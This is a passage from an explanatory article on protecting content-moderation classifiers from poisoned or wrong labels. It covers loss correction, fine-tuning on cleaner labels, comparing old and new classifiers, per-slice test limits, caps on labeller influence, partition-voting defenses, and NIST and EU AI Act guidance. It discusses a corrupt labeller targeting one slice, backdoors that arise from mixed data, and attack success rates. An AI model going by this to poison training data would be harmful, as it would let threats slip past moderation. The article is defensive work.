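Downweighting suits labels that are unreliable but still informative. With a weight of *w*, the score in the half-slice case is

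400 / (500 + 500*w*),

so the classifier flags the slice only if *w* is below 0.6. If the platform's threshold is 0.7, *w* has to be below about 0.14, which is close to deletion. When all 1,000 labels say "harmless", no weight above zero helps, because no label in the slice contradicts them.

Finding more of the wrong labels doesn't always improve the retrained classifier. In the half-slice case, deleting 200 of the 400 wrong labels raises the score to exactly 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, deleting one more makes the classifier flag the whole slice, and deleting the remaining 199 changes no decisions.

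In real networks, deleting more of the wrong labels can stop helping while much of the damage remains. Dey and Islam tested deletion on photographs that an attacker had mislabeled to evade one of the detection tests. One test caught 28.4% of the wrong labels and another caught 45.0%. After deletion and retraining, the attack still succeeded on 24.2% of the targeted images with the first test and 22.2% with the second. With three training runs, that difference could be due to chance.

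Engineers also have to test the model after retraining it on the final mixture of data, because Clarke and colleagues found that corrupted examples that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data.

### Allowing for errors in the loss

Another option, called loss correction, leaves the labels alone and changes how training uses them. Engineers first estimate an error matrix from a trusted sample:

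| Correct label | Chance that the recorded label is "violating" | Chance that it is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 1 − *a* | *a* |
| Harmless | *b* | 1 − *b* |

The classifier's score *s* still stands for the probability that a post really breaks the policy. The training program uses the matrix to convert this score into the probability that the recorded label is "violating",

*r* = (1 − *a*)*s* + *b*(1 − *s*),

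and calculates the loss from *r*. For posts with trusted labels, it uses *s* directly. The loss on a group of posts is lowest when *r* equals *q*, the group's share of "violating" labels, so training moves the score towards

*s* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This correction works for the tired moderators described earlier, who miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts, whatever the topic. If half the posts in some group are violations, the moderators flag 36% of them. The corrected score is (0.36 − 0.02)/0.68 = 0.5, which matches the true share of violations.

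A single matrix can't represent errors confined to one slice. If the labeller handles half the slang slice and there are no other errors, labellers miss 400 of the platform's 10,000 violations, so *a* is 0.04 and *b* is 0, even though labellers miss half the violations within the slice.

| Labeller's share of the slice | Uncorrected score | Corrected with one matrix for all posts | Corrected with the slice's own matrix |
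|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | impossible |

Correcting with the general matrix spreads the missing violations over every kind of post. In the second case, *a* is 0.08 overall, and the correction raises the scores of posts without the slang term from 0.093 to 0.101, even though their labels were all correct, and does not fix the scores in the slice. Using the slice's own matrix, with *a* = 1, would require dividing zero by zero, because the slice's labels contain no information about which posts are threats.

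Estimating the matrix also takes many trusted labels. A random sample of 500 posts contains about 50 violations, and in the second case the labeller would have mislabelled about four of them. That gives an estimated error rate on violations of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. Estimating a separate matrix for every slice would require a sample like this from each one, and a platform that had already found the bad slice would often do better to relabel it.

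### Finishing training on cleaner labels

A platform with a small set of good labels can train a model on all its data first, then continue training it on the good labels alone. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested this on Civil Comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They kept the original human labels on 46,232 comments and labeled another 878,620 with neural networks that imitated the human raters. These networks were more biased than the raters about comments mentioning identity groups, such as religions or ethnic groups.

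The classifier was BERT, and AUC here is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cleaner labels only | 94.2% to 94.3% |
| All labels, treated alike | 94.2% to 94.3% |
| All labels, with a separate output layer for each kind | 94.7% |
| All labels, then the cleaner ones only | 94.9% |

Training on the 46,232 cleaner labels alone worked about as well as training on all 924,852 labels treated alike, and using the cleaner labels last worked best. The order of training mattered more than the method used in the first stage, since loss correction and the other methods all ended up within 0.1 points of one another after further training on the cleaner labels.

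The repair did not remove the bias. Nanda and colleagues paired non-toxic comments that mentioned an identity group with non-toxic comments that did not. An unbiased classifier would score the comment mentioning the group as more toxic half the time. Averaged over 13 groups, every classifier they trained did so 67.7% to 68.2% of the time. The one trained only on the cleaner labels was the least biased, but only very slightly.

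A likely reason is that the cleaner labels were biased too. Nanda and colleagues called them clean only because they were less biased than the others, and training can't remove a bias that the better labels also contain. The benefit was also sensitive to label quality. When they raised the accuracy of the imitated labels from 95% to 95.5%, the gain from the final stage fell from 0.6 points to 0.1.

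A repair can also go too far. In 2025, Min and colleagues corrected a bias towards long answers but created one towards short answers. Testing for both biases after retraining would have caught this.

### Comparing the old and new classifiers

Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before launch. In a dark launch, both score the same live posts but only the old one's decisions take effect. A company can also run both on past posts, or let the new classifier make decisions for a small share of traffic.

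Suppose the live classifier learned from correct labels, but the labeller then marked the whole slang slice "harmless" in the next training set. On 100,000 posts with the same make-up as the training data, the comparison would give these results:

| Posts | Number | Flagged before, passed now | Passed before, flagged now | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the slang term | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
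| All others | 99,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |

A change of 1% is easy to overlook, since retraining normally alters some decisions. Here, the changes are all in one slice and go in the same direction. Software can find such a pattern without correct labels by counting the changes separately for each word, language and topic. Reviewers can then read a sample of 50 changed posts, of which about 40 would be threats that the new classifier lets through. A random sample of 50 posts from all traffic would contain, on average, only 0.5 changed posts.

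The comparison can't reveal an error that both classifiers share. If the labeller has been approving these threats for years, the live classifier already misses them, so the comparison shows no change when a new classifier misses them too. A large change would first appear when a repaired classifier flagged 1,000 posts that the platform used to pass. A rule that automatically blocked large changes in one slice would then keep the faulty classifier in service, so reviewers should examine any unusual change and decide whether to release the new classifier.

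### A fixed test with limits for each slice

Bursztein recommends a "golden" dataset of curated attacks and normal content that a classifier must handle accurately before launch. This test is meant to catch errors that the old and new classifiers share. If it stays fixed, engineers can compare successive classifiers on the same posts. Staff have to label the dataset as carefully as any trusted sample and update the labels when the policy changes.

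The platform needs separate limits for the share of violations missed and the share of harmless posts flagged in each important slice, because an overall pass mark would again hide poor results on the slang slice. It should set these limits before anyone sees the new classifier's results.

A test with too few posts can reject a good classifier. Suppose the platform wants 95% confidence that the classifier misses less than 10% of threats written in slang. It could test the classifier on 29 such threats and allow no misses, because a classifier that misses 10% would pass only 4.7% of the time. But a classifier that misses just 2% would fail this test 44% of the time. With 100 threats and a maximum of four misses, the classifier that misses 10% would pass 2.4% of the time, and the one that misses 2% would pass 95% of the time.

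Testing harmless posts in the slice is just as important. The crude classifier in the running example recognises only the slang term, so even after a perfect repair of the labels it gives every post in the slice a score of 0.80 and flags them all, including the 200 jokes and other harmless posts. It would pass a test made up only of threats, but it would fail a limit on false positives because it needs features that separate threats from jokes as well as correct labels.

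If a retrained classifier fails on one slice, the platform can still release it and send posts from that slice to human reviewers. This may be the safest choice when the live classifier misses every slang threat and the new one catches them but flags too many jokes. Holding the release makes sense if reviewers can't handle the extra posts, or if the new classifier has become worse on other slices. Delay also carries risk, because it keeps a classifier with known faults in use.

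### Limiting what one source can do

Simple precautions before training the classifier would have limited the damage. Bursztein advises companies to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Companies can cap the number of examples from each source, or give each additional example from the same source less weight.

The cap on each labeller's share has to apply within each slice. A labeller who handles the entire slang slice supplies only 1% of the dataset, so an overall cap of 5% would not affect them. If nobody may label more than 20% of any slice, one bad labeller can lower the slang slice's score only to 0.64, which is still above 0.5. Two working together could lower it to 0.48. With a cap of 10%, it would take four to lower it that far. Capping within slices means that small languages and specialist topics need more qualified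 reviewers, or their posts have to wait longer for one.

Caps apply to individual accounts, so they give little protection against one person with many accounts or a team trained from the same faulty guide. Random assignment, which fair comparisons between labellers already require, also prevents labellers from choosing the posts they want to influence. Each post should be assigned at random among people qualified to judge it, since giving Tagalog posts to people who can't read the language would add errors.

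User reports need separate treatment because reporters choose which posts to report. Bursztein advises against letting reports trigger penalties directly. A platform should check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. For training data, a reviewer could check a random sample of reported posts before the platform uses any of the reports as labels.

### Voting among separately trained classifiers

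Another kind of protection is meant to keep wrong labels from changing a decision even if nobody finds them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

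In the version designed for wrong labels, the rule ignores the label, so changing a label also affects only one group. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a post, with 700 voting "violating" and 300 "harmless". Each changed label could turn at most one "violating" vote into a "harmless" one. After 199 changes, the vote would be at worst 501 to 499, so the post would still be flagged. The 200th could produce a tie, which counts as "harmless". In general, the number of changes a decision is guaranteed to withstand is about half the winning margin.

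Levine and Feizi tested both versions on the CIFAR-10 photographs. "Changes withstood" is the largest number of changes for which at least half the test images were guaranteed to still be classified correctly.

| Changes covered | Groups | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or removed images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Added or removed images | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
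| Changed labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| Changed labels only | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| Changed labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

Using more groups can increase the margin, but it leaves each classifier with less data. This affects the labels-only version much less because its classifiers all share features learned from the whole collection without labels. That version assumes the attacker hasn't altered the images.

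The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, and it concerns stability rather than correctness. If the classifiers misjudge a post for some other reason, the vote can be stable and wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

The guarantee does not cover the running example, in which the labeller changed 800 labels. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers is guaranteed to withstand at most 500 label changes. Covering 800 would take more than 1,600 groups. Each classifier would then have about 60 labelled posts, and many classifiers would have no posts containing the slang term.

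A platform could instead group labels by account, so that everything one person labelled goes to the same classifier. That person's errors could then change only one vote, however many there were. With 50 groups and a vote of 35 to 15, nine corrupted groups could not reverse the decision. But if one person had labelled the whole slang slice, the other 49 classifiers would never have seen the term in training and would have to judge slang posts by their other features, just as after deletion.

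*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. There may be little more to gain, because according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true and each classifier learns as efficiently as possible from its data, voting among separately trained classifiers already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

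### What official guidance requires

In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for attacks on a single slice. The guide, which NIST describes as voluntary, recommends access controls, checks on the data, and records of where the data came from and whether anyone has altered them. It also notes that most research on targeted attacks assumes the attacker can't change labels, because the attack is easy for someone who can. A corrupt moderator can change labels, so much of that research doesn't address the case that matters most here.

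NIST is still preparing more detailed security controls. Its January 2026 outline covers predictive AI, which includes classifiers (NIST, 2026). The examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, but several of the controls would suit moderation. Organisations would deploy a model only once it met quality standards they had set themselves, which could include limits for each slice. They would also assess the effects of changes to the data pipeline, and give people and software access only to the datasets they need. NIST may also add a control for provenance, the record of where data came from.

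As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only the outline for predictive AI. The project's new name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 and does not require organisations to use the controls.

NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, related guidance would cover incidents involving training and test data, and NIST may add advice on logging, provenance and forensic evidence. An investigator would need these records to trace a bad label to its source. National Law Review notes that a separate draft cybersecurity profile extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data, which makes it relevant to labels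 bought from a vendor.

The EU AI Act sets a binding rule, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* guidance mentions measures to prevent data and model poisoning. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

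Annex III of the EU AI Act has no general entry for content moderation, so most moderation classifiers probably fall outside Article 15, although a system that also serves a listed purpose could be covered. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models. Article 55 could apply to the developer of a large language model that a platform uses to label content, but it would not require the platform to check that model's labels.
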